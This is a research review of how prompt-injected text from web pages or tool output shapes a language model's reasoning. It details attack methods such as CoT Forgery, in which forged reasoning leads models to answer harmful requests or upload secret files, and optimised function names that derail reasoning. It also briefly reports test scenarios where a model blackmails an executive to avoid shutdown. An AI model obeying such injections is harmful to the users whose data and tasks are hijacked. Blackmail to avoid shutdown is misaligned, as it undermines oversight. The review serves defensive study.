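# How untrusted text influences a language model's reasoning once the model restates it

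## How outside text enters a model's reasoning, and what has to be measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them as if an authorised person had given them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and they often repeat parts of what they have just read. If a model repeats the attacker's instructions, they appear in both the source and the model's reasoning. It is harder than it looks to find out whether the copy in the reasoning adds to the influence of the original.

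### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave, defines these as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, 2025). Given a sequence of tokens, called the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probabilities depend only on the context and the model's fixed numerical weights, so an earlier question, a fetched web page and the model's own last sentence affect the next token only by being in the context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as a single continuous stream.

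Developers divide the stream into roles, which identify the speaker of each stretch of text, and mark each role with a role tag. OpenAI lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (whatever a program returned). The application sets the role from outside, so text on a web page cannot officially change its own role from tool to user. Instructions from different sources can conflict, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of authority levels for settling such conflicts. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority. Such text is called untrusted, meaning that a model may use it as information but should not follow instructions in it.

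Reasoning models add another kind of text, the reasoning trace (or chain of thought), which they write for themselves before acting or answering. They generate it token by token into the same stream as everything else. Traces normally include some repetition. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude begins by restating the request, then tries approaches and checks intermediate results.

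Like outside text, the model's own messages have no authority in OpenAI's ranking, and the Model Spec warns against letting them influence how the model interprets higher-level rules. But Ye and colleagues point out that reasoning tags exist to mark text for the model to trust and act on. This seems hard to avoid, since a model that re-examined every conclusion in its notes would gain nothing from having written them. So text with no authority to give instructions can end up in the model's reasoning, where text routinely influences what the model does next.

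Outside text that a model restates in its reasoning can also remain in its context from the start of a long job until near the end. When a Claude model pauses to use a tool, the developer has to send its reasoning back unmodified along with the tool's result. Anthropic's recent models, including every Opus model since Claude Opus 4.5, also keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in context by default.

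### A shopping list, step by step

An agent is a model that works in a loop of tool calls. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to prompt injection, describes the agent's context before each turn as the system prompt, the list of tools, the user's request, and the agent's past actions alternating with the observations its tools returned. Only the observations come from outside the trust boundary, but they may also contain instructions the agent should follow, such as an instruction on a sign-up page to enter the code just sent by email. A rule to ignore every instruction in tool output would therefore prevent the agent from completing many legitimate tasks.

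Suppose a user asks an agent to read a lentil soup recipe on a web page and save a shopping list. The model writes a call to its page-reading tool, and the software fetches the page and appends the text to the context under a tool tag. Below the ingredients, the page contains a request to include a jar of mustard in any list made from it. The soup has no mustard, and the user never mentioned any. The source span is this request where it first appears in the context.

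The model then reasons about the lentils, onions and stock, works out quantities, and perhaps mentions the mustard. If it does, that mention is a restatement. Finally, the model writes the call that saves the list, with or without mustard. By then the line from the page and the sentence in the notes are both in the context, and each token of the list depends on the whole context. Reading the transcript won't show which of the two led the model to include mustard.

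The restatement can take three forms. A verbatim copy repeats the page's line word for word in the trace. An attributed report names the source, as in "the page says to add mustard". An adopted plan, such as "I need to add mustard", omits the instruction's provenance (the record of where it came from) and has the same form as a sentence the model might have written about the lentils.

Restatements in real traces can be harder to classify. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agents in AgentDojo, a test environment of simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks with planted instructions. In one banking run, the model mistook the planted instruction for a note from the user, wavered between it and the real task, and then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. The model's restatement has the form of an attributed report but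 names the wrong source, so an experimenter who sorted restatements by grammar alone would group it with those that attribute the text correctly.

Sometimes a model acts on untrusted text without restating it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a run in which GPT-5 clicked the attacker's button without any written reasoning, though the planted text had asked for brevity and may have suppressed the reasoning. Jia and colleagues describe a model that was asked about a bill and, halfway through its reasoning, had mentioned neither a password nor the planted text. It then changed the account password as the attacker wanted, and so did all four continuations that the researchers sampled from that halfway point. The source text can therefore influence a model without being restated, so the useful quantity to measure is how much influence a restatement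 adds.

### Two differences

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. To separate the page from the notes, an experimenter needs this rate under four conditions, with the source present or removed and the restatement left in or taken out. Here are some invented numbers for the mustard:

| Invented attack success rates | No restatement | Restatement |
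|---|---|---|
| Source present | 10% | 25% |
| Source removed | 0% | 6% |

The effect of restating is the difference along the top row, 25 minus 10, or 15 percentage points. It measures how much repeating the line makes things worse while the page is still in view. The residual effect is the difference along the bottom row, 6 minus 0, or 6 points. It matters for any system that discards a web page after reading it but keeps the notes, because the attack would still have a 6-point effect after the page was gone.

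The two can differ. In this example the page alone gives 10%, the restatement alone gives 6%, and together they give 25%, 9 points more than their sum. This suggests that the restatement may work partly by drawing the model back to the page. If both values in the bottom row had been 0%, deleting the page would have ended the attack, however large the effect of restating was before the deletion. If the top row had instead fallen from 10% to 3%, restating would have protected the model.

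Researchers also have to measure the bottom left cell, because a model might put mustard on a list for unrelated reasons. The "no restatement" cells need something in place of the restatement, ideally a neutral sentence of about the same length, because the arrangement of the context can itself affect the result. Jia and colleagues moved the tool descriptions from the system prompt to after the newest tool output and changed nothing else. On the banking tasks, attack success for Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without reasoning, fell from 48% to 29%.

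Results also vary between runs of the same task. For most of the models Jia and colleagues tested, two runs ended the same way 90% to 99% of the time with reasoning off. With reasoning on, agreement ranged from 65% to 94%. On three of their four groups of tasks, Qwen3-8B needed between 3 and 11 runs per task for a majority vote to reliably give the more likely outcome. Small rates are even harder to estimate precisely. With a hundred runs per condition, a measured rate of 6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%.

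### Why the experimenter has to set the restatement

A much easier study would use existing transcripts to compare how often the model was hijacked when its trace repeated the planted instruction and when it didn't. But the model's own behavior determines which group each run falls into, so a difference in hijacking rates wouldn't by itself show that repeating the instruction had an effect.

Another invented example shows how large this error can be. In 200 of 1,000 runs, something has already tilted the model towards complying, perhaps the wording of the page or an early turn in the reasoning. These runs comply 80% of the time, and the other 800 comply 5% of the time. Restating the instruction has no effect on compliance in either group, but the tilted runs dwell on the instruction and restate it 90% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. As a result, 154 of the 380 runs with a restatement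 comply, a hijack rate of 41%, compared with 46 of the 620 runs without one, a rate of 7%.

This selection problem can also bias results in the other direction. If a model that is already wary quotes the line in order to refuse it, restating will look safer than it is. Jia and colleagues studied AgentDojo's banking tasks, using only starting points from which some runs complied with the injection and others resisted. Most of the complying runs discussed the injection early in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of the resisting runs. Mentioning the instruction showed that the model had noticed it, but did little to predict whether the model would comply.

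In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that read résumés and decided whom to interview. When its reasoning trace contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer was no 99% of the time, yet the sentence had almost no causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes planting the concept "antibiotic" in a small model that had been asked for a haiku about a quark. In its trace, the model claimed that the user had corrected themselves and now wanted antibiotics, which never happened, and it then wrote a haiku about antibiotics. Someone reading only the trace would attribute the haiku to the imaginary correction, but the planted concept caused both.

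To remove this problem, experimenters can set the reasoning text themselves instead of letting the model choose it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does this with a model that navigates from visual input. The experimenters replace the model's reasoning with a fixed text about a right-hand exit and leave the images, instructions and weights unchanged, so any change in the decisions must come from the text. *Project Ariadne* (2026) writes this operation as $do(s_k = s'_k)$, where the experimenter sets reasoning step $k$ to a chosen text and reruns the agent from there. In the mustard example, the experimenter would run the same context many times with the restatement written in and many times with it left out.

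If a restatement written in by hand has no effect, the reason may be only that the sentence didn't fit the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues worked with simulated scenarios in which a model may blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, and inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning trace. Handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other traces, had effects close to zero. When the researchers instead resampled the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped altogether. Resampling from a shared starting point also avoids most of the selection problem, because both groups of runs share the same text until they diverge. Some of the problem remains, because a sentence that repeats the instruction may also approve of it.

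Testing a restatement's influence by removing it is also difficult. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single reasoning step rarely made a meaningful difference. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. Macar and colleagues found that deleted ideas often came back a few sentences later, so they had to resample repeatedly until the ideas stayed out. In the recipe example, the model can bring up the mustard again because the page is still in context.

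The same paper offers a good template for the bottom row of the table. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected traces that ended in the hinted answer without ever mentioning the hint. They then moved growing portions of each trace into a prompt that had no hint. The hinted answer became more likely, mostly gradually, as they included more of the trace. So a trace can carry the influence of a source it never restates. In a test of the residual effect, both arms need the same surrounding reasoning, or this influence will be counted as part of the restatement's effect.

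Outsiders cannot run that test on some of the strongest models. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a prefill, which is text that someone else writes into the model's turn for it to continue, and Anthropic returns only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check on every account using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. If a developer edits the messages before a block of reasoning, the request fails, unless the developer has opted to have the reasoning dropped instead. Anthropic wants to stop rivals from extracting the reasoning to train their own models, but the check also prevents researchers from deleting the page while keeping the notes. Evidence on the residual effect has to come from models with open weights or from the laboratories.

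### Four views

There are four views of what such experiments should find. The first is that text gains authority by sounding like the model's own thought, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. If so, an injected instruction should do more damage when the model adopts it as a plan than when the model reports it as something the page says. The second emphasises copying and self-conditioning, a model's tendency to continue in line with its own earlier output, and predicts that a restatement will keep influencing the model after the page is removed. A third, more hopeful view, which *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) describes as a common expectation, is that reasoning about an injected command lets a model recognise it as an anomaly and reject it. Restating the command should then make the model less likely to follow it. The fourth is that the trace only reflects an influence already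 at work, in which case both differences should be near zero, however often the model repeats the injected text in hijacked runs.

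## The view that text gains authority by sounding like the model's own thought

If a model's later steps rely on its earlier reasoning, they should also rely on any text the model mistakes for that reasoning. An attacker can exploit this only if the model identifies its reasoning by a feature the attacker controls. Attackers can't set the role tag, but they can imitate a writing style. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify reasoning mostly by style, and so rely on a planted passage that sounds like reasoning as they would on their own. They built an attack to test this and then looked for the mechanism in a model's internals.

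A model may ignore a web page's instruction to upload a password file because it recognizes that the instruction came from a tool, in which case rewording the instruction shouldn't help the attacker. Or it may refuse because training taught it that requests for password files are usually attacks, in which case an unfamiliar attack could succeed. Standard benchmarks can't distinguish these explanations, since the model refuses either way. Ye and colleagues wanted an attack that would work only on a model that had lost track of the instruction's source.

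### Forged reasoning

The researchers call the attack CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought". A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a harmful request and samples of the target's reasoning style, and wrote a passage in that style concluding that an invented policy allowed the request. The researchers put the request and the passage into one user message and sent it without refining it.

The 313 requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. The targets were six OpenAI models: the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and three sizes of GPT-5. The models complied with 0% to 4% of the bare requests. With the forgery attached, o4-mini and both gpt-oss models complied more than 80% of the time and the GPT-5 models 17% to 52% of the time. The average across all six was about 60%. The attack also succeeded on models from three other developers, at rates of 92% for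 GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

In that test the user is the attacker. A second experiment is closer to the recipe page with the mustard. An agent with a command line and a file of secrets had to summarise a Wikipedia page that arrived as tool output. The researchers prepared 100 pages in two versions. One contained a hidden command to send the secrets to an outside server, and the other added a paragraph of forged reasoning in favour of the command. The plain command led to an attempted upload in 0% to 2% of runs on most models, and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With the forged reasoning, the range was 56% to 70%. In one transcript the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, but it still uploaded them.

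The forged pages contained an extra paragraph arguing for compliance, so the agent test alone doesn't show whether the attack worked because of the argument or the voice. Two variations on the chat test give better evidence. In one, Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with ridiculous ones, such as a policy that allows the request because the user has a lucky coin or is wearing a green shirt. Success was 60% with the absurd justifications and 63% with the plausible ones. In the other, a model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with a large drop on every model. Persuasion is a poor explanation for these results, since changing the voice reduced success far more than making the argument much worse.

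### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues trained role probes to find out which role the model assigned to the forged text, because compliance alone doesn't show this. A role probe is a small classifier that estimates a token's role from its hidden state, the long list of numbers the model computes for that token at each layer.

To train the probe, the researchers took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long and none written for a chatbot. They made five copies of each passage and put one inside each role's tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Some templates place the assistant's text later in the context, so they padded the other copies with filler to keep position from revealing the role. They then ran the copies through the model and recorded the hidden state of each token in the passage, excluding the tags. Because the words are the same in all five copies,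 a systematic difference between the hidden states has to come from the tags. Ordinary chat logs would be bad training data because text inside user tags also reads like something a user would write, so the probe could learn either cue and the researchers couldn't tell which.

The probe itself is a multinomial logistic regression. It has a list of weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role $r$, and it turns the hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$ into a probability for each role:

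$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

CoTness is the probability a probe assigns, based on the model's hidden state at a token, that the token is inside reasoning tags. Userness, Toolness and Systemness are the equivalent probabilities for user, tool and system text. CoTness doesn't directly measure how much the model relies on the token.

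Ye and colleagues tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and the user's messages 3%. When they deleted all the tags, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness. The probe had learned only how tags affect a hidden state, yet reasoning style alone produced the same reading, even when the tags marked the text as the user's.

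The check on further models used different roles. Across 200 conversations and four models, user-written messages placed inside tool tags kept a Userness of 76% to 88%. If the models had identified roles by tags, Userness should have been almost zero. The messages' Toolness never exceeded 20%.

Position, like style, can override a tag. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100% on Systemness, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%. The model apparently treats early text as system text, which may help explain why system prompts influence the model less as they get longer.

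### From role scores to compliance

The researchers then ran the probe on the StrongREJECT attacks against gpt-oss-20b. The forged passages averaged 79% CoTness even though they were inside a user message, while the model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%. One likely reason is that the mannerisms of reasoning are denser in the forgeries than in real reasoning. The rewritten forgeries averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness, so the model mostly represented them correctly, as user text.

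Partial rewrites gave intermediate results:

| Change to the forgery | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The levels don't quite match Ye and colleagues' other figures. The same model complied more than 80% of the time in the main test, and fully rewritten forgeries averaged 29% CoTness across the whole set. The ordering is still informative, because success falls along with CoTness, and replacing just one two-word phrase lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points.

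The researchers then pooled all 626 attempts, half with the original forgery and half with the rewritten one, and grouped them by CoTness. Attempts succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. The researchers measured CoTness on the input, before the model had generated any tokens.

A parallel experiment tested ordinary agent injections, in which the attacker imitates a user. Ye and colleagues placed the same command to upload secrets in 212 templates. Some labeled the text as the user's in plain words, some used the message markers of other companies' models, and some labeled it as tool output or gave it no particular role. Templates that presented the text as the user's made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Across 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.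 In a regression that controlled for the declared role, ten more points of Userness still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

The CoTness result is more open to doubt. It pools original and rewritten forgeries, so sorting by CoTness largely separates the two kinds, and anything else the rewriting changed would produce the same slope. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b. The results went in the same direction, but CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. About 95% of the difference in the model's internal activity between original and rewritten forgeries also lay outside the directions that the probes measure.

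Mogford then tried to change the model's internal state directly, using 16 harmful requests. Pushing hidden states towards "reasoning" changed the CoTness reading but barely changed compliance. The method was too weak to test role confusion, because even a direction built specifically to change compliance failed to do so. Replacing the hidden states of the original forgery with those of the rewritten one cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much. The experiment therefore leaves open whether CoTness tracks something that causes compliance or something that only accompanies it.

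Ye replied online under the name charlescye, agreeing that the probe's directions measure perceived role but don't cause it, and that rewriting a forgery changes many things at once. Ye's causal argument relies on the agent experiment, in which the command never changes and compliance can't cause Userness because it comes later. A hidden third factor would have to respond to real role tags, respond to false declarations of role, and drive compliance, and Ye argues that any such factor is perceived role or a part of it. This is a good argument for Userness, but restated text depends on CoTness, and the researchers had no equally clean way to vary that role while keeping the words fixed.

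*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) offers some outside support. It compares five internal signals on two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. For one of these signals, Gupta and Tembey adapted a role probe to measure the Systemness of planted text. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is guessing. On Qwen the probe scored 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. On Gemma the gap was much smaller, 0.80 against 0.76. Another signal, based on how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the planted text, identified successful attacks better on both models. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also produce such gaps.

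Ye and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (weights) and leave larger ones to future work. They used linear probes, which rely on the assumption that the model represents each role as a direction in its hidden states. All the evidence linking CoTness to attack success comes from gpt-oss-20b. In their online write-up, they add that this model separates all the roles especially well, and that clean separation of reasoning is less common in other models. CoTness may therefore be harder to measure on those models, whether or not they are equally vulnerable to attack.

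### Fake reasoning in an open competition

Attackers working without any theory have also had some success with fake reasoning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models by planting text in what the agents read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and did not mention it in its reply to the user. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded.

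The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest success rate, at 4.3% over 13,878 attempts. Telling the agent to suspend its critical or safety-related thinking came second, at 4.1% over 13,494 attempts. Chance could easily produce a gap this small. The average attempt combined about four strategies, so the ranking doesn't show how much the fake reasoning contributed. When the organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks on all the models, those with fake reasoning worked 27% of the time, compared with around 30% for the three best strategies. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may expect different formats of reasoning.

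The organisers also turned off thinking for most models, to be fair to models that don't have it. Only Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. The other ten models had no reasoning trace in which to restate the planted text, so any advantage fake reasoning had against them didn't depend on such a restatement. Dziemian and colleagues planned to run models with and without thinking in the next contest. The organisers have since held several more rounds, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

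### From resemblance to repetition

The forgeries in Ye and colleagues' experiments appeared in user messages or tool output, and attacks could succeed without the model repeating them. The study therefore shows that text can influence a model by sounding like the model's own reasoning. A restatement like the mustard note, by contrast, starts as outside text that doesn't sound like the model, and the model then brings it into its reasoning.

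The model did restate the forged reasoning in some of these attacks. In one published example, the model's own reasoning adopts the logic of the forged policy before it gives the harmful answer. But the researchers never removed or inserted such a passage, so it is unknown how much restating contributed to the 60% success rate. CoTness predicts success before the model has written anything, but it would do so whether a convincing forgery affected the answer directly or by getting the model to restate it.

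The theory predicts different effects for the three forms of restatement. If style outweighs tags, the model should still treat a line that reads like a user's order as a user's order after copying it verbatim into its reasoning, so the copy would help the attacker little. An adopted plan such as "I need to add mustard" has both the tag and the style of the model's own reasoning, so it should help the attacker most.

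Attributed reports, such as "The page says to add mustard," are a hard case for the theory. That sentence is in the voice of reasoning and would probably score high on CoTness, but a model that trusts it only has to accept that the page says so, which is true and harmless. CoTness concerns who is speaking, while the danger depends on whose instruction the sentence describes. For restating to give the quoted instruction more authority, the model would have to lose the words "the page says" between the note and the action, or keep them and disregard them. The probe results don't show whether either happens.

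A first step would be to take role readings of the same instruction on the page and inside the model's reasoning, with and without the attribution. Ye and colleagues mostly tested the reverse, text in a trusted voice under an untrusted tag. But their probe learned to recognise neutral web text inside reasoning tags, which suggests that a bland sentence can pick up CoTness from the tag alone when no strong style competes with it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) likewise describes an internal mark, set by the message's role header, that identifies text as the model's own. A restated line would sit under a genuine header with real reasoning on either side, which may matter because the forgeries started with low CoTness that rose as the passage went on.

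The experimenter would still need to show that higher CoTness changes what the model does, using the comparison along the top row of the mustard table. They would also have to separate repeating an instruction from approving it. Every forgery in the chat test included a statement that the request was allowed, while a note that merely mentions mustard includes no such statement. If only notes that approve the instruction raised the attack success rate, the danger would come from the model's approval, and repetition alone would be harmless. The effect may well also differ between models, as the effect of thinking tags does in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026).

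The effect may also be shrinking. The models in the forgery experiments date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues write that leading closed models now mostly resist the attack. They think these models have learned to distrust their own reasoning, not to track sources better, and charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks is the cause. Such a model would give less weight to forged thoughts, and presumably to restated ones. It would also give less weight to its own genuine conclusions, and its written reasoning would become a poorer guide to what it will do next.

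## The view that copying and self-conditioning carry the influence forward

Restating an instruction could add to its influence even if the model never loses track of who wrote it. Nearby words tend to have the most effect on a model's next token, and a model usually continues a text in the direction it has been going. The line about mustard may be thousands of tokens back by the time the model writes the shopping list. If the model repeats the line in its notes, the words are now close to the list and part of the reasoning the model is continuing.

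### A planted name in two places

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used this idea to design an attack in *When LLMs Copy to Think*. A user asks a reasoning model to check some code from the internet, and the model mentions functions by name as it thinks. The attacker, who controls the code but not the user's request or the model's output, gives a function a name chosen to disrupt the model's reasoning once the model repeats it. The name contains no instruction that a person could read.

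Let $i$ be the user's request, $b$ the code before the planted name, $t$ the name and $a$ the code after it. The model writes some reasoning $p$ and then copies the name. The attacker wants to maximise the probability of a chosen continuation $y$:

$$P(y \mid i \oplus b \oplus t \oplus a \oplus p \oplus t)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The planted string appears in the input as the source span and again in the reasoning, where the model restates it verbatim immediately before the continuation.

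The researchers searched for such strings by swapping tokens, guided by the model's internal gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model's weights. They tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with a harmless 35-line program. They targeted five behaviors: endless repetition, ending the output, refusing the request, ending the reasoning early, and declaring a safe function vulnerable.

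In the easiest version, the search changed only the copy of the name in the reasoning, leaving the name in the code fixed, and it succeeded on all five targets. When both copies had to match, it still succeeded on repetition, refusal and the false report of a vulnerability, but it failed every time on the two targets that required the model to emit a special end marker. This may be a failure of the search, since changing the name in the code also changes everything the model computes after it. The search took about six hours for a single case.

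Both versions used one fixed request and one fixed stretch of reasoning. A practical attack would need a name that works across many requests and many stretches of reasoning. Li and colleagues planned to optimise over 25 stretches of reasoning, and then over 25 requests as well, but they ran neither because they estimated the computing times at 80 days and more than 8,000 days. Nobody knows whether the optimised names generalise. However, a handmade name, made of one word repeated several times, sent an 8-billion-parameter model into an endless loop whether the user asked it to find vulnerabilities, summarise the code or repair it.

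The formula also takes for granted that the model copies the name. If $c$ stands for copying, the overall chance of success is

$$P(y) = P(c)\,P(y \mid c) + P(\text{not } c)\,P(y \mid \text{not } c)$$

and the search raised only $P(y \mid c)$. Li and colleagues don't report how often a model would copy a long string of gibberish exactly, or how often the attack would succeed without a copy. The experiment therefore says little about how much the copy adds to the source. The easiest version does show that a string in the reasoning can steer the next words when the source doesn't contain it. But these were strings that a computer had optimised for the purpose, and an ordinary sentence about mustard may have much less force.

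### Errors in the model's own history

Self-conditioning is a looser kind of continuation, in which the model copies a pattern in its earlier output but not necessarily the words. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result.

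If a model had a constant probability $p$ of getting each step right, it would complete $H$ steps without error with probability $p^H$. At 99% per step, that probability falls to one half after 69 steps. The models in the study did worse than they would have at a constant rate, because their accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Either the growing context or their own earlier mistakes caused this decline.

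To separate these causes, the researchers kept the number of turns the same, rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so a wrong total at turn 40 didn't automatically make turn 41 wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose.

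With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100, so scale had largely solved the problem of length. But their accuracy still dropped as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at producing whatever fits the context, which after a long list of wrong sums means producing another wrong sum.

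Qwen3 models with thinking enabled kept stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues conclude that thinking fixes self-conditioning, and for this task it did. But their software removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the model's input included its old totals without the reasoning behind them. They name this removal as one possible cause of the stable accuracy, alongside training that rewards correct answers over likely continuations. They also noticed that the new reasoning never referred back to the old answers.

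The experiments had to keep the old reasoning in context for the Gemma 3 models, because these models think step by step only when asked and stop if their earlier turns contain no reasoning. The Gemma models did self-condition. The comparison with Qwen is imperfect, because the models were trained differently and it is hard to write convincing false reasoning for a hundred turns. Still, an agent that keeps its notes from one tool call to the next resembles the Gemma setup more than the Qwen one.

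Evidence from within single traces is weaker. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, in a test of state tracking, errors occurred in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% of steps after a wrong one. A difficult problem would also produce clusters of errors, so this ratio can't show that one mistake caused the next. *FoE* (2026) describes a plausible way for one mistake to cause another, which is that later steps reuse a wrong value or assumption. Correcting a later mistake usually doesn't prevent new ones while the original is still in the context.

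### Drafts that the model has already rejected

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that thinking before answering does not make a model safe from bad text in its context, although the Qwen result might suggest that it does. They gave 11 reasoning models hard problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with or without a wrong draft solution in the prompt. They told the models to check the draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a correct solution. The drafts came from strong open models, so a draft was sometimes the model's own earlier work and sometimes another model's.

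Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems. On problems from a 2025 student competition, Qwen3-32B fell from 50% to 37% and gpt-oss-20b from 59% to 21%. The strongest models lost less. GPT-5 fell from 91% to 85%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, though a model that solves nearly everything has little room to show an effect.

Correct drafts generally improved performance, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the loss. The new solutions also resembled the wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured the distance between two solutions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' solutions were closer to a wrong draft when it was in the prompt than when they wrote from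 scratch.

Telling a model that the draft was wrong didn't reliably help. With a prompt that repeatedly labelled the draft incorrect, Nemotron-32B recovered most of its loss on the competition problems. But gpt-oss-120b scored 61% without a draft, 49% with an unlabelled draft, and 40% when the draft came with a warning.

The researchers also looked only at runs in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. On the same competition, gpt-oss-20b still scored 34%, compared with 57% from scratch. Qwen3-32B showed no loss there, but it fell from 65% to 49% on another competition and from 55% to 43% on graduate-level science questions. The Nemotron models often did better than they had without a draft. This selection favours the models, because runs in which a model spots the error are likely to be its better runs. A loss here is therefore strong evidence that rejecting a text doesn't always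 end its influence.

A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to manipulating restatement. A model that checks a draft step by step more or less has to repeat it, so Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check. On the competition problems, gpt-oss-20b scored 42% without the instruction and 21% with it. On the science questions, Qwen3-32B did better with the instruction, scoring 34% rather than 23%. The instruction changes more than the amount of repetition, and a reasoning model may check a draft without being asked. Still, the Qwen3-32B result counts against the idea that going over bad text always strengthens its influence.

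### One earlier mistake

In a simpler intervention, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and asked the question again without anyone pointing out the mistake. For three small open models answering without thinking, accuracy across six multiple-choice tests dropped by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

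The planted answers were wrong options chosen at random, so they weren't mistakes the model was especially likely to make. Nam and colleagues measured how often later errors matched them on a test with four options per question. If a model spread its errors evenly across the wrong options, a third would match by chance. After ten planted mistakes, between 75% and 99% of later errors matched across seven open models.

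This matching rate is closer to an attack success rate than the drop in accuracy is. Suppose a model answers 60% of such questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly, choosing each wrong option about 13% of the time. If a planted answer reduces accuracy to 40% and three quarters of the errors match that answer, the model chooses it 45% of the time. That is a rise of about 32 points, compared with a 20-point drop in accuracy.

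### Why thinking helps in one study and not in another

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled ignored bad history in the running-sum task and suffered from bad drafts in the harder one. The designs differ in several ways:

| | Sinha and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong text | Bare totals from earlier turns | Worked solution to the same problem | Answer to the same problem |
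| Apparent author | The model | Unnamed, in the user's message | The user or the model |
| Told to examine it | No | Yes | No |
| Thinking models | Qwen3 unaffected | Most affected, the strongest only slightly | Gemini 2.5 Pro affected |

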